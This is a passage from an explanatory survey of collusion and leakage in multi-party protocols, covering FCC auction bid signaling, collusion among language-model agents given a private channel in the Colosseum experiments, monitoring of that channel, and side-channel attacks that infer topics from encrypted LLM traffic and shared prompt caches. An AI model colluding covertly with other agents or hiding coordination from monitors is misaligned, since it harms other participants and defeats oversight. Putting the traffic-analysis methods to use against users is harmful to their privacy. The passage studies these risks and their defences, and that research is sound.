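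The stronger guarantee holds fully under composition, so a designer can replace a trusted party with a collusion-preserving protocol anywhere in a larger system, even while other protocols are running. (The 2012 paper states that the earlier mediated work claimed no form of composition, which overlooks the 2009 theorem.) The stronger guarantee also solves a problem with protocols that depend on an honest player to notice cheating. In a larger protocol, Ben and Carla may have to carry out one step by themselves, with nobody there to stop the game.

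For almost any function, Alwen and colleagues construct such a protocol and a matching mediator. The mediator runs an ordinary secure protocol internally for all the players. It splits the state of each player's program between itself and that player, so neither can read or change it alone. The players also need a way to register their keys. As before, the guarantee against collusion assumes an honest mediator. If the mediator is corrupt, the protocol still provides ordinary security, which here also holds when other protocols run alongside it.

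Ben and Carla could also use the protocol's progress as a shared clock to coordinate their actions elsewhere. The construction therefore hides the current round from the players. They can still tell when the result arrives, and the definition has to allow this.

Such a mediator is a strong requirement, but little of it can be dropped. Alwen and colleagues prove that any channel on which players can compute arbitrary functions in a collusion-preserving way must isolate the players, produce its own randomness, and be programmable, so that it can behave differently for different functions. Neither an ordinary network of connections between the players nor a broadcast channel isolates them.

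### Trusted devices and honest preparation

*Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator* (Ciampi, Lu and Zikas, 2020) replaces the mediator with trusted hardware tokens, small devices that each player must receive from an honest maker. The players otherwise need only a broadcast channel that shows who sent each message. The protocol is collusion-preserving as long as nobody quits. If somebody does, the inputs are still safe and everyone learns who quit, so the group can impose a penalty that makes quitting unprofitable. Ordinary security remains even if the tokens are compromised.

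*Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge* (Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2022) returns to the idea of leaving each player only one acceptable message, but without envelopes. Each party publishes a single message in advance that fixes its later random choices. An observer who only reads the traffic can then detect any attempt to hide a signal. In the paper's hypothetical test, the sender receives a random bit after the preparation, and the protocol passes if no receiver can guess the bit noticeably more than half the time in runs that the observer accepts.

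One example is a government computer that holds classified data and becomes infected with malware. If the preparation took place before the infection, the malware can't smuggle the data out in the computer's proofs. The same preparation can serve for any number of later proofs if the parties use encryption that lets them compute on encrypted data.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues also suggest their method for online poker, where it would save the players from meeting to exchange envelopes. But at least one of the two parties to a proof has to be honest during the preparation. Abdolmaleki and colleagues show that if both are dishonest from the start, such proofs are possible only for statements that anyone could check without a proof. A computer infected after the preparation meets the honesty condition, but Ben and Carla, who agreed to cheat before the game began, do not meet it when one of them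 has to prove something to the other.

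## Permitted moves used as signals

Even a collusion-free protocol lets Ben signal to Carla by choosing which cards to replace. He can keep or replace each of his five cards, which gives him 32 options, so the choice can carry up to log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Lepinski and colleagues call this game-intrinsic communication and think that a protocol should not prevent it, because an honest dealer would announce the move too.

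If an agent has *m* permitted moves that the others can tell apart, each move can carry at most log₂ *m* bits. In practice it usually carries less because the best move for signaling may be a poor move in other ways. In a card game, for example, it may mean discarding a card the player should keep.

Only a change in the rules can narrow this channel, either by allowing fewer moves or by showing the others less of each move. In Poker′, an honest dealer announces only how many cards Ben has replaced. There are six possible announcements, so an announcement can carry at most 2.6 bits, but the envelope protocol can't enforce that limit.

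### Market numbers in the last three digits

From August 1996 to January 1997, the FCC auctioned 1,479 radio licences for mobile phone services, three in each of 493 numbered markets. All stayed open until a round passed without a new bid, which took 276 rounds. FCC rules restricted what bidders could tell one another about their strategies. But after each round, the FCC published every bid and the name of the company that made it.

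Bids in the FCC spectrum auctions were in whole dollars and often ran into the millions, so choosing the last three digits cost a bidder almost nothing. Some companies apparently used those digits to send market numbers. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe a contest between US West and McLeod for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota (market 378).

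| Round | Rochester (market 378) | Waterloo | Marshalltown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | | McLeod $287,000 | McLeod $56,000 |
| 58 | McLeod $795,000 | | |
| 59 | US West $875,000 | US West $313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod $345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod $963,000 | | |
| 64 | US West $1,059,000 | | US West $62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod $69,000 |

McLeod had held the high bid in Waterloo since round 24. US West outbid it there with an amount ending in 378, and McLeod had to raise its bid by $58,000 to retake the lead. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, US West did the same in Marshalltown. McLeod retook Marshalltown for $13,000 more than its earlier bid and left Rochester to US West.

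Three free digits have 1,000 possible values, so each bid could carry log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. A market number needs only about 9.

Replacing the FCC with a secure protocol would have made no difference, because the FCC already collected the bids and announced them correctly, as a trusted party would. A protocol would also have announced the $313,378 bid. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Wireless Firms Settle Bid-Rigging Suits* reports that government lawyers described the FCC as an unwitting participant in the scheme.

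### What the signals were worth

Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids for signs of retaliation. They looked for a bidder that lost the lead on a licence it wanted and soon outbid the same rival in a market where it had recently shown no interest. A program found 559 candidates. After checking these by hand, they kept 37 disputes, 23 of which involved market numbers. The retaliating bidder won the licence within five rounds in 12 of the 23 disputes with numbers and 7 of the 14 without. The numbers don't seem to have made retaliation much more effective, although the samples are small and the selection was partly subjective.

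The estimate of lost revenue compares what bidders paid for licences won through retaliation with what those licences would have cost otherwise, as predicted from prices in markets without signals. The shortfall was between $12.3 million and $17.5 million, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. This may be far too low, because bidders retaliate where competition is fierce and prices are already rising, and because threats that work immediately leave no retaliation to find.

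Second, they compared bidders. Six of the 153 regularly used signals and won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On two of the three blocks of licences, these six paid $3.06 per person covered, after adjustment for differences between markets, which was 31% less than the $4.41 other bidders paid. (Cramton and Schwartz give 36% because they divide the difference by the average of the two prices.) On the third block, which the FCC had reserved for smaller companies, the adjusted difference was 16%, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

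The six may have paid less for other reasons. AT&T was the largest of them, and rivals may have avoided bidding against a company with so much money. When AT&T led on one of two equivalent licences, other companies often preferred the one it wasn't leading on, even when it cost up to 50% more. But AT&T's wealth can't be the whole explanation, because the other five paid even less per person than AT&T on those two blocks ($2.07 against $2.77, before any adjustment).

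### Removing the digits

The legal case began with a dispute over Lubbock (market 264) and Amarillo (market 013), both in Texas. According to the Department of Justice's *Complaint* (1998), a company called Mercury wanted Lubbock, while its rival High Plains was bidding for both. Mercury put Amarillo's number at the end of its Lubbock bids, then started bidding in Amarillo with Lubbock's number at the end. High Plains gave up Lubbock, although it would have paid more than Mercury's bid, and Mercury then stopped bidding in Amarillo.

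The FCC fined Mercury but later reversed its decision because its rules had not clearly forbidden such bids, according to RCR Wireless' *Carriers Say DOJ Consent Decrees Overpublicized Lawsuit Filings*. In November 1998, the Department of Justice brought antitrust suits against Mercury and two other bidders, Omnipoint and 21st Century. All three settled and agreed not to use coded bids in future FCC auctions. No court ruled on the facts. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1999) against Mercury rested on the company's consent, and a representative of 21st Century insisted that it had done nothing wrong.

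The FCC also changed the auction software so that bidders could only raise a bid by preset increments. There were nine increments, so the amount of a bid can carry log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits instead of about 10. Three bids can still encode any market number, since 9³ = 729, but signaling this way can be expensive. The largest increment was 90%, and a bidder who chose it to send a code might have to pay the resulting price.

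Preset increments don't restrict which licence a company bids on. If a bidder could choose freely among all 1,479 licences, that choice would carry up to 10.5 bits, slightly more than the three digits did. In practice the choice is narrower, because a bidder's deposit limits what it can bid on and any bid may win.

NorthCoast's contest with NextWave over Canton, Ohio, shows that a bid can work as a signal even when its last digits don't identify a market. After NextWave bid $861,000 for Canton, NorthCoast bid $1,339,011 in Harrisburg, where NextWave had been leading for more than 100 rounds. NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011, which was not a market number. NextWave paid to retake the lead in Harrisburg but did not bid for Canton again.

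In a 2006 submission to the FCC, the Department of Justice argued for hiding bidders' names until the end of the auction. Without names, a company can't tell whom to make a deal with or whom to punish. Phone companies objected that they needed to know who was likely to run the neighbouring networks, and with what technology. In a declaration for T-Mobile, Cramton also supported keeping the names public, and pointed out that few bidders had retaliated and that those who did had only sometimes succeeded. The Department replied by citing his own finding that the bidders who retaliated had paid significantly less.

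A single sealed round would remove the channel. The Danish farmers submitted one schedule each and saw nothing until the auction was over, so nobody could respond to anyone else's bid. But bidders in the spectrum auction also used the open rounds to learn what the licences were worth, which was hard to judge for a new technology.

### Language models with a private link

The effect of collusion is easier to measure in an experiment, because researchers can run the same task with and without a way to collude. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this with teams of language-model agents in *Colosseum*. Their tasks are distributed constraint optimization problems (DCOPs), in which agents exchange messages to find the choices with the best total score. In one task, each agent represents a software engineer and picks at most one job from a shared list. Only the agent knows its engineer's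 skills and free hours. The team scores points for finished jobs, especially urgent ones, and loses points for effort and for every job that two agents pick.

The team's *regret* is the difference between the best possible total score and the score it achieved. To see who benefits, Nakamura and colleagues also calculate each agent's regret, which is how many more points it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The *coalition advantage* is the other agents' average regret minus the coalition's. If two colluding agents could each have earned 1 more point and the others 4 more on average, the advantage is 3.

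In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents got a private channel in addition to the public one. Nobody told them to collude, and their instructions were otherwise unchanged. Another language model rated the team's messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. Across 19 models, the private channel raised this rating by 0.51 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the agents may have gained nothing.

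The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is about what chance would produce, so Nakamura and colleagues overstate the result when they summarise it as showing that most models have a propensity to collude. Some of the private messages also look harmless. In one, an agent claims a job and suggests that it and the recipient avoid duplicates, which helps the whole team. The best evidence for collusion in actions comes from GPT-4.1-mini, whose advantage rose by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30) in a larger test with 50 pairs of runs. But Nakamura and colleagues chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, and they describe the test as exploratory.

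When Nakamura and colleagues did tell the two agents to maximise their joint score, the advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. Even then, what the agents said did not reliably predict what they did. Models with a larger rise in the collusion rating did not show a larger rise in advantage. In some runs, agents planned to collude and then made ordinary choices, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Agents based on the model Kimi K2 did not take the better jobs available and gained no significant advantage, even when they were allowed to choose first.

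Monitoring the private channel reduced the average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 in 40 pairs of runs with agents told to collude. A second model read the agents' private messages and reported suspicious ones on the public channel. It flagged any private agreement about who would take which job, whether or not the agreement hurt the others. The monitor therefore doesn't have to infer the agents' intentions, but it will also flag harmless coordination.

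### Judging moves by their harm

A permitted move can have an innocent explanation. In *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998), the Department of Justice listed several reasons a company might suddenly bid on a new licence. The company may have changed its plans, spotted a bargain, or had to stay active to keep its right to bid later. It may also want to raise a rival's costs or warn the rival off another licence. Market numbers in bids removed much of this ambiguity for both rivals and prosecutors, and intent is harder to prove without them. Cramton and Schwartz make no claims about what any bidder intended.

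Low prices don't prove that anyone sent a signal. Suppose two identical items are for sale and two bidders each want both. If each bids for only one, the auction ends immediately at the lowest price, and each may prefer this to competing for both items at higher prices. They can reach this outcome without communicating.

Measuring harm avoids the need to prove intent. The FCC could introduce preset bid increments without proving what any company had intended, as long as it had reason to think that letting bidders choose the digits was costing it money. In the *Colosseum* experiments, comparing paired runs shows the effect of adding a private channel, whatever the agents meant by their messages. It doesn't show whether the effect comes from secrecy or only from the extra room for messages.

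But harm is hard to measure without a good baseline. Nobody could rerun the spectrum auction without signals, so estimates of the damage differ widely. To measure the coalition advantage, the auditor must also know which agents belong to the coalition. Agents can also have high regret simply because they chose badly.

Whether an auditor detects collusion also depends on what they measure. In a simulated hospital, Nakamura and colleagues told some agents to favour themselves without reducing the total score. When the coalition included the agent that controlled supplies, the total stayed close to normal while the coalition usually scored higher than the others, so an auditor who looked only at the total would have missed the collusion. Even the coalition advantage can fail to reflect harm, because it is calculated with everyone else's choices held fixed. If colluding agents take the best jobs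 first and the penalty for duplicates is high, the others may have no better choice left, so their regret is zero.

Harm also doesn't measure how much information has leaked. Ben can use his discards to tell Carla about his queen, but both may still lose the hand.

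## Timing, message length and network traffic

An agent can leak information deliberately, as when Ben uses his discards to signal to Carla, or by accident through side channels, such as the time it takes to reply or the length of its messages. Anyone who can time the replies or observe the network traffic can exploit these channels, including outsiders who take no part in the computation.

Suppose Ana's assistant asks Ben's assistant whether Ben has a free hour on Tuesday. Ben's assistant checks the eight working hours in order and stops at the first free one. Each check takes 10 milliseconds, so each busy hour delays the reply by another 10 milliseconds. A yes after 40 milliseconds means that Ben is busy for the first three hours and free in the fourth, but Ana's assistant should have learned only that he has a free hour that day.

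If each hour is equally likely to be free or busy, only one day in 256 has no free hour. The answer is therefore nearly always yes and reveals 0.04 bits on average. The delay reveals almost 2 additional bits.

A proof of security doesn't rule out leaks through timing, because arrival times aren't part of an agent's view. If they were, the simulator would have to imitate them too. A simulator given only the answer "yes" has no way to determine whether the delay should be 10 milliseconds or 40. It could imitate the delay only if the delay depended only on the result, the coalition's own inputs and chance.

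Encryption doesn't hide the length of a message. As McDonald and Bar Or explain in *Whisper Leak* (2025), the usual encryption for internet traffic adds a constant number of bytes to each message, so an encrypted "yes" is still one character longer than an encrypted "no".

### Code that takes the same time for every input

Programmers who write cryptographic software follow a strict rule that neither a program's running time nor the memory addresses it uses may depend on private data. The addresses matter because a processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory. A program that looks up row 7 of a table leaves traces there, and another program on the same machine may be able to detect them by timing its own lookups.

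To follow the rule, Ben's assistant has to check all eight hours every time and reply after 80 milliseconds instead of an average of about 20. The rule can add more work to other operations. A program that has to choose between two calculations according to a secret bit *b* computes both results, *x* and *y*, and keeps *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y*. The simplest safe way to read one entry at a secret position in a list of 1,000 is to read all 1,000.

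A program's path can depend on private inputs without leaking extra information if the agreed result already reveals that path. In the Danish auction, for example, the final price revealed the path of the binary search.

Many MPC protocols avoid secret-dependent steps by evaluating a fixed circuit, in which every gate runs whatever the inputs are. But each agent's own program still handles that agent's input unencrypted, and the steps it takes while doing so can depend on the input.

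*Garbled circuits* let two parties, Ana and Ben, compute on encrypted truth tables. Ana picks two random labels for every wire in the circuit, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, she encrypts the output label in each row of the truth table with that row's two input labels, then shuffles the rows. She sends Ben the labels for her input bits, and he gets the labels for his own by oblivious transfer. With one label for each input wire, he can decrypt exactly one row of a gate's table, which gives him the label for the output wire. He continues gate by gate until he reaches the result. Ana's labels look random to him, so he can't tell which of them stand for 1.

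In a common design, the label for 1 is the label for 0 combined with a secret number Δ, which is the same for every wire. If a programmer writes this as "if the bit is 1, combine the label with Δ", the program takes slightly longer for a 1, say 23 processor cycles instead of 20. Someone who measures 23, 20, 23 and 23 cycles then knows that Ana's input is 1011, without breaking any encryption.

*Time Is Money, Friend! Timing Side-Channel Attack Against Garbled Circuit Constructions* (Hashemi, Forte and Ganji, 2024) showed that timing can expose the garbler's input, which here is Ana's, in several garbled-circuit programs. The attack needs to observe only one run, which matters because the parties use each garbled circuit only once, so an attacker can't repeat the measurement and average out the noise. Timing differences of a few processor cycles last about a billionth of a second and are hard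 to measure across a network, so an attacker who relies on them will usually need access to the machine itself.

A program can avoid a secret-dependent "if" by doing the same work in both cases. It can multiply Δ by the input bit, which gives either Δ or 0, and combine the label with the product. This adds almost no computation, but an optimizing compiler may turn the multiplication back into an "if", so someone has to check the compiled code as well.

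When the slowest run takes far longer than a typical one, a random delay may add less time than making every run equally slow. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) proves that a suitable random delay makes the running time differentially private if a change in the input can change the running time by at most a known amount.

Ben's assistant would do better to always take 80 milliseconds, which is faster than adding random delays and leaks nothing. Its running time can vary by 70 milliseconds, so with ε = 1 the usual Laplace noise would also average 70 milliseconds in size. Half of that noise is negative, and the assistant can't reply before it has finished, so it would have to add a fixed wait of about 435 milliseconds to keep the chance of an impossible delay below one in 1,000. Random delays are more useful in a long search through a million records, where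 one person's record hardly changes the running time.

### The topic of an encrypted conversation

Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. An internet provider, or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, can see the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted packets but can't read their contents.

The sequence of token lengths reveals far more than the length of the whole answer. An answer of 100 tokens, each one to eight characters long, has 701 possible total lengths, so its total length carries at most 9.5 bits. If each token is sent in its own packet, the sequence of lengths can carry up to 100 × log₂ 8 = 300 bits. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used a language model to find plausible sentences that fitted such a sequence. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that they reconstructed 27% of responses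 and inferred the topic of 53%.

McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, trained classifiers to recognise a single topic from packet sizes and times, using 28 models from many providers. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each to every model 100 times. They also asked 11,716 unrelated questions. They tested the classifiers on versions of the money laundering question that were not in the training data.

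McDonald and Bar Or's main score is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged as the attacker tries to catch more and more of the target conversations. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. (They say above 98%, but their table doesn't support that.) The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes usually revealed more than packet timing. For Mistral Large, the score was 100% with sizes alone and 64% with timing alone.

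An observer who monitors a whole network for conversations about money laundering needs a very low false alarm rate, because almost all the conversations are about something else. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target conversation. They report that, for 17 models, an attacker could catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

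The evidence for this perfect precision is weaker than it sounds. For four of these models, the projected share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% when the attacker tries to catch half the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test conversations would produce this drop. If the test was that small, it can't show how rare false alarms are. A classifier that raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 unrelated conversations on average would still raise none in such a test about one time in ten. On the imagined network, it would raise 50 false alarms for every correct one, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or themselves recommend a conservative interpretation.

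The experiments used real commercial services, but with the researchers' own questions, one topic and a single question per conversation. Ordinary traffic is more varied and might make the attack harder. However, the classifiers improved with more training data, and a real observer could combine evidence from many conversations by the same person.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced countermeasures in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each streamed message, as Cloudflare had done after the attack by Weiss and colleagues. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several had not replied by November. The 28 scores describe the services before these fixes.

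### Which agent is running, and what it is working on

AI agents produce more distinctive traffic than chatbots because they use tools. An agent that makes pictures may send a short description, pause while the image is being made, and then cause a large burst of data. An agent that searches the web produces one burst when it retrieves pages and another when it writes its summary.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used such patterns to tell 50 agents apart. They sent each agent prompts designed to make it use its main functions, then trained a classifier on the number of packets and the amount of data in short slices of time. When all the traffic came from these 50 agents, the classifier identified the right one 86.7% of the time. When they added traffic from unfamiliar agents, the median F1 score across the 50 agents was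 above 0.80, compared with above 0.85 without it. An F1 score falls with both missed detections and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

The agents someone uses can reveal their occupation. A person who often consults an agent for diagnosing diseases is probably not a software engineer. Zhang and colleagues divided occupations into 12 groups and gave their system three guesses at each user's group, which would succeed 25% of the time by chance. The system succeeded for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs where language models are especially useful, and for 58.9% across all occupations. It also succeeded for 69.1% of 49 real participants, using their preferred agents as evidence.

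A research agent that runs on the user's own computer keeps prompts away from AI companies, but it still has to visit websites. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) found that such agents visited 70 to 140 different domains for a single question. If those domains include clinics, support forums and medical sites, someone watching the network traffic can guess the subject without seeing any page.

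Jeong and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct a user's question from the domains an agent visited and the times of the visits. It recovered over 73% of the question's purpose and subject matter on a similarity measure they designed, but this figure is not the share of questions recovered word for word. It could also infer up to 19 of 32 personal traits from several sessions. The attack still worked with 40% of the domains hidden, but it assumes that the user has no VPN and that the observer can read the names of the websites. Decoy questions, or agents that visit fewer specialised sites, made it 29% less effective on average, with little harm to the agents' work.

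When agents work as a team, an observer may recognise their task from one member's traffic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, had teams of two to five agents carry out ten kinds of work, including bargaining, contract analysis and bug fixing. The observer saw encrypted traffic between the agents and their language model but none of the messages between agents. In some teams all the agents talked to one another, and in others a central planner handled all communication.

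Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the kind of work a team of agents was doing from its network traffic. With the whole team's traffic, accuracy was 85.3% without a planner and 86.0% with one, compared with 10% by chance. The paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 90.7%. With only one agent's traffic, accuracy was 66.5% without a planner and 78.0% with one. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when they trained the classifier on one form of organisation and tested it on the other.

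These results come from more controlled laboratory conditions than those of *Whisper Leak*. All the teams used the same small model on a local server, and Pouryousef and colleagues captured the traffic inside that system, before ordinary network delays could affect it. Every run belonged to one of the ten kinds of work, so the test can't measure how often the classifier would mistake some other activity for one of them, such as contract analysis.

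According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, an observer needs access to the network path and a trained model for each agent and provider. Even then, the observer gets only a probable answer and can't tell which program or user produced the traffic. That might be useless to an employer looking for unauthorised agents, but an internet provider doesn't need to identify the program and already knows whose connection it is watching.

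### Caches shared between users

Agents that work for different people may use the same AI provider, and one customer's prompts can then affect how long another waits for a reply. Providers often store the results of processing a prompt in a *prompt cache*, so that a later prompt with the same beginning gets a faster reply. If customers share the cache, a fast reply can mean that someone else recently sent the same text.

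Say a law firm's assistant starts its prompts with "Summarise the merger talks with", followed by a company's name. An attacker who knows this wording can try one company after another and look for an unusually fast reply. The attacker can time each guess cleanly only once, because the attacker's own prompt also enters the cache. McDonald and Bar Or describe an attack of this kind by Zheng and colleagues, which also requires the attacker to share a server with the victim.

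In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu and colleagues looked for prompt caches in live commercial services. They compared response times for prompts that might be cached with those for new prompts, and calculated how likely the difference was to arise by chance. They found caches shared between users at seven providers, including OpenAI. They used their own prompts in place of a victim's.

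In one series, researchers sent the same prompt 25 times to an OpenAI model that converts text into a list of numbers. Of ten replies, eight took between 78 and 118 milliseconds, and the other two took 36 and 38. The two fast replies also contained slightly different numbers from the rest, which would give an attacker a second clue. Caches were harder to detect when prompts were shorter or had less opening text in common. An attacker can therefore most easily detect the use of long, predictable prompts, such as a standard set of instructions with a confidential document attached. To do this, the attacker must already have the document, and would learn only whether someone is using it.

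A provider can prevent this leak between customers by giving each one a separate cache. Customers still benefit from caching when they repeat their own prompts, but not when different customers send the same text. Agents that share an account can still learn about each other's prompts.

### What the defences cost

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. They measured random padding on live traffic and used recorded traffic to simulate batching and dummy packets. The scores in the table measure how well the attacker recognised the target topic before and after each defence.

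| Defence | Extra bandwidth | Extra delay | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-time code | None | Every run is as slow as the slowest | Message lengths |
| Random padding | A few characters per message | Almost none | Times and approximate lengths (97.5% → 92.9%) |
| Batches of five tokens | None | Readers wait for five tokens | Size and time of each batch (98.2% → 94.8%) |
| Dummy packets | Two to three times the traffic | None | Part of the original pattern (98.1% → 93.3%) |
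| Fixed sizes and schedule | High | High | When the exchange starts and ends |

Random padding is weak because its effects average out over many packets. The attacker can't rely on the size of any single packet, but a long answer still produces more data than a short one. Even so, McDonald and Bar Or think the attacker's lower score under padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks.

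In the tests, batching worked much better for most of the other models, and five tokens per batch removed most of the risk. But some services that already sent tokens in groups were still vulnerable. The attacker scored 99.1% against Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus, which sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and 91.2% against Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six. A provider therefore has to test its own service and can't just copy another's batch size. When the attacker used only packet sizes, dummy packets lowered the score from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini but barely changed it for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

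Padding is even less useful for a team of agents. Pouryousef and colleagues removed all information about packet sizes and data volumes, as perfect padding would, and their classifier still identified the team's task 54.0% of the time without a planner and 58.7% with one. The remaining clues were in the order and timing of the work.

Sending packets of equal size at fixed intervals also removes these clues, but the overhead depends on what the agents exchange. If a chatbot's answers average 150 tokens and can be as long as 1,000, padding them all to 1,000 takes almost seven times the data. Rounding each length up to the next power of two at most doubles the data. For answers of up to 1,024 tokens, it leaves 11 possible lengths, which can reveal at most 3.5 bits instead of 10. This protects only the total length, so the service would still have to hide the pattern of individual packets.

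Ben's assistant could follow a fixed schedule with very little overhead, because its replies are short and their format is predictable. It could answer every request after exactly 100 milliseconds with a 256-byte message. But an observer could still count the messages. If the assistants stop as soon as they find a time that suits everyone, the observer can tell from the number of rounds how many proposals failed. To hide that as well, the assistants would have to agree on a maximum number of rounds and fill the unused ones with dummy proposals.

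## Measuring how much a protocol's messages reveal

Agents can compute any function securely, but the protocols for doing so are often too slow or complicated for everyday tasks, so many agents use simpler ones that leak. *Protocol leakage* is whatever the messages of a run reveal beyond the agreed result. It ranges from almost nothing to every private input. Anyone choosing between a leaky protocol and a slower, secure one needs to know how much the leaky one reveals.

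### Comparing two numbers bit by bit

Suppose Ana and Ben each hold a number from 0 to 3 and want to know whose is larger, or whether the two are equal. They write their numbers in binary, as 00, 01, 10 or 11, and each announce the first bit. If the bits differ, whoever has the 1 has the larger number, and they stop. If the bits are the same, they announce their second bits.

Ana's number is larger in six of the sixteen possible pairs: 1 and 0, 2 and 0, 3 and 0, 2 and 1, 3 and 1, and 3 and 2. An observer who hears only that Ana's number is larger can't rule out any of the six, but one who also hears the bits can. If Ana holds 3 and Ben holds 0, their first bits are 1 and 0 and the exchange ends there. Ana could have 2 or 3 and Ben could have 0 or 1, so four pairs remain. If Ana holds 1 and Ben holds 0, they have to announce both bits, and the observer learns both numbers.

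Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Schapira (2009), in *Approximate Privacy*, turned this comparison into a measure, the *privacy approximation ratio*. For a given pair of inputs, it is

(number of input pairs consistent with the result) / (number of input pairs consistent with the messages).

The ratio is 6/4 = 1.5 for 3 and 0, and 6/1 = 6 for 1 and 0. A ratio of 1 would mean that the messages revealed nothing beyond the result.

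| When the exchange ends | Pairs of this kind | Consistent with the result | Consistent with the messages | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First bits differ | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Second bits differ | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Numbers are equal | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The protocol's worst-case ratio is the largest one, 6. Its average-case ratio weights each pair by its probability, which gives 3.25 if all sixteen are equally likely. (Feigenbaum and colleagues count a tie as a win for the first party. The two possible results then have ten and six pairs, and the average is 5.5.)

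Asking the questions in a different order can't bring the ratio down to 1. In a protocol without random choices or encryption, each message depends only on the sender's own number and the earlier messages. The observer is therefore left with one set of possible numbers for Ana and another for Ben, and any combination of the two is possible. On a grid with Ana's numbers along one side and Ben's along the other, these pairs form a rectangle, but the six pairs in which Ana's number is larger form a staircase. Any such protocol has to cut the staircase into at least three rectangles, and its messages show which one contains the true pair. Cryptographic protocols can avoid this limit.

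So far the observer has been an outsider, but Ben knows his own number, so for him we should compare only the numbers that Ana might hold. If he has 0 and learns that hers is larger, he can infer from the result alone that she has 1, 2 or 3. If she has 3, her first bit narrows this to 2 or 3, a ratio of 3/2. If she has 1, he learns her number exactly, a ratio of 3.

The difference between the two observers grows with the size of the numbers. For *k*-bit numbers, all equally likely, the average ratio for a participant is *k*/2 + 1, which is 11 for numbers up to about a million (*k* = 20). For an outsider, Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can average much less than 2^*k*, which is about a million when *k* = 20. Ana and Ben can protect against the outsider by encrypting their channel, but that doesn't protect them from each other. The participant's 11 is also only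 an average, and every such protocol has some pair of 20-bit numbers for which one participant's ratio is at least 2^(*k*/2) = 1,024.

### The price of a perfectly private auction

In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two people bid $3 and $6 for a headset. The auctioneer needs to know who won and that the price is $3. If the bids arrive in sealed envelopes, the auctioneer also learns that the winner bid $6, and might set a minimum price of $5 the next time this bidder wants a headset.

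An ordinary ascending auction avoids this. The price rises one dollar at a time until somebody drops out, and the auctioneer never learns how much more the winner would have bid. The auction's ratio is exactly 1. Brandt and Sandholm had shown that this is essentially the only perfectly private protocol for a second-price auction with two bidders, again without cryptography. But the auction must go through the prices one by one. With a million possible prices, the bidders may have to give about two million yes-or-no answers, while writing down both bids takes only 40 bits.

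Feigenbaum and colleagues studied a compromise in which the auctioneer first asks whether each bid lies in the upper or lower half of the price range, then halves the range again, and so on for a fixed number of steps. If that doesn't settle the winner and the price, the auctioneer runs an ascending auction within the remaining range. The table applies their formulas to two bidders and 2²⁰ equally likely values. The ratios are for the auctioneer, and the numbers of bits are rough maximums.

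| Auction | Average ratio | Bits from the bidders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ascending | 1 | 2,100,000 |
| 3 halvings, then ascending | 2.9 | 262,000 |
| 10 halvings, then ascending | 6.5 | 2,070 |
| Halving to the end | 11 | 40 |
| Sealed bids | 699,000 | 40 |

Halving to the end needs no more communication than sealed bids and has a far lower average ratio, but for some values its ratio is very high. If one bidder values the item at 1 and the other at 0, the halving continues until it has exposed both numbers, even though the result would have been the same if the winner had valued the item at a million. The ratio is then about a million. Feigenbaum and colleagues conjectured that protocols with a low average ratio exist for any distribution of values, but they proved their average ratios only for equally likely values.

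The ratio also treats all remaining possibilities alike. Narrowing a bid to a thousand neighbouring amounts gives the same ratio as leaving a thousand amounts spread over the whole range, though the first reveals the bid to within a fraction of a percent. Feigenbaum and colleagues suggest variants that account for how far apart the remaining inputs are, or how plausibly a bidder could claim one of the distant ones.

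### Scheduling as an optimization problem

Real schedules involve several agents and more than one question, which makes it harder to count input pairs. Researchers usually describe such tasks as DCOPs, the distributed constraint optimization problems that the *Colosseum* experiments also used. Each agent controls one or more variables, and each variable has a finite list of possible values. A constraint assigns a cost to every combination of values of the variables it links. The agents look for the values *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ with the lowest total cost. If each constraint links two variables, this total is

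Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ),

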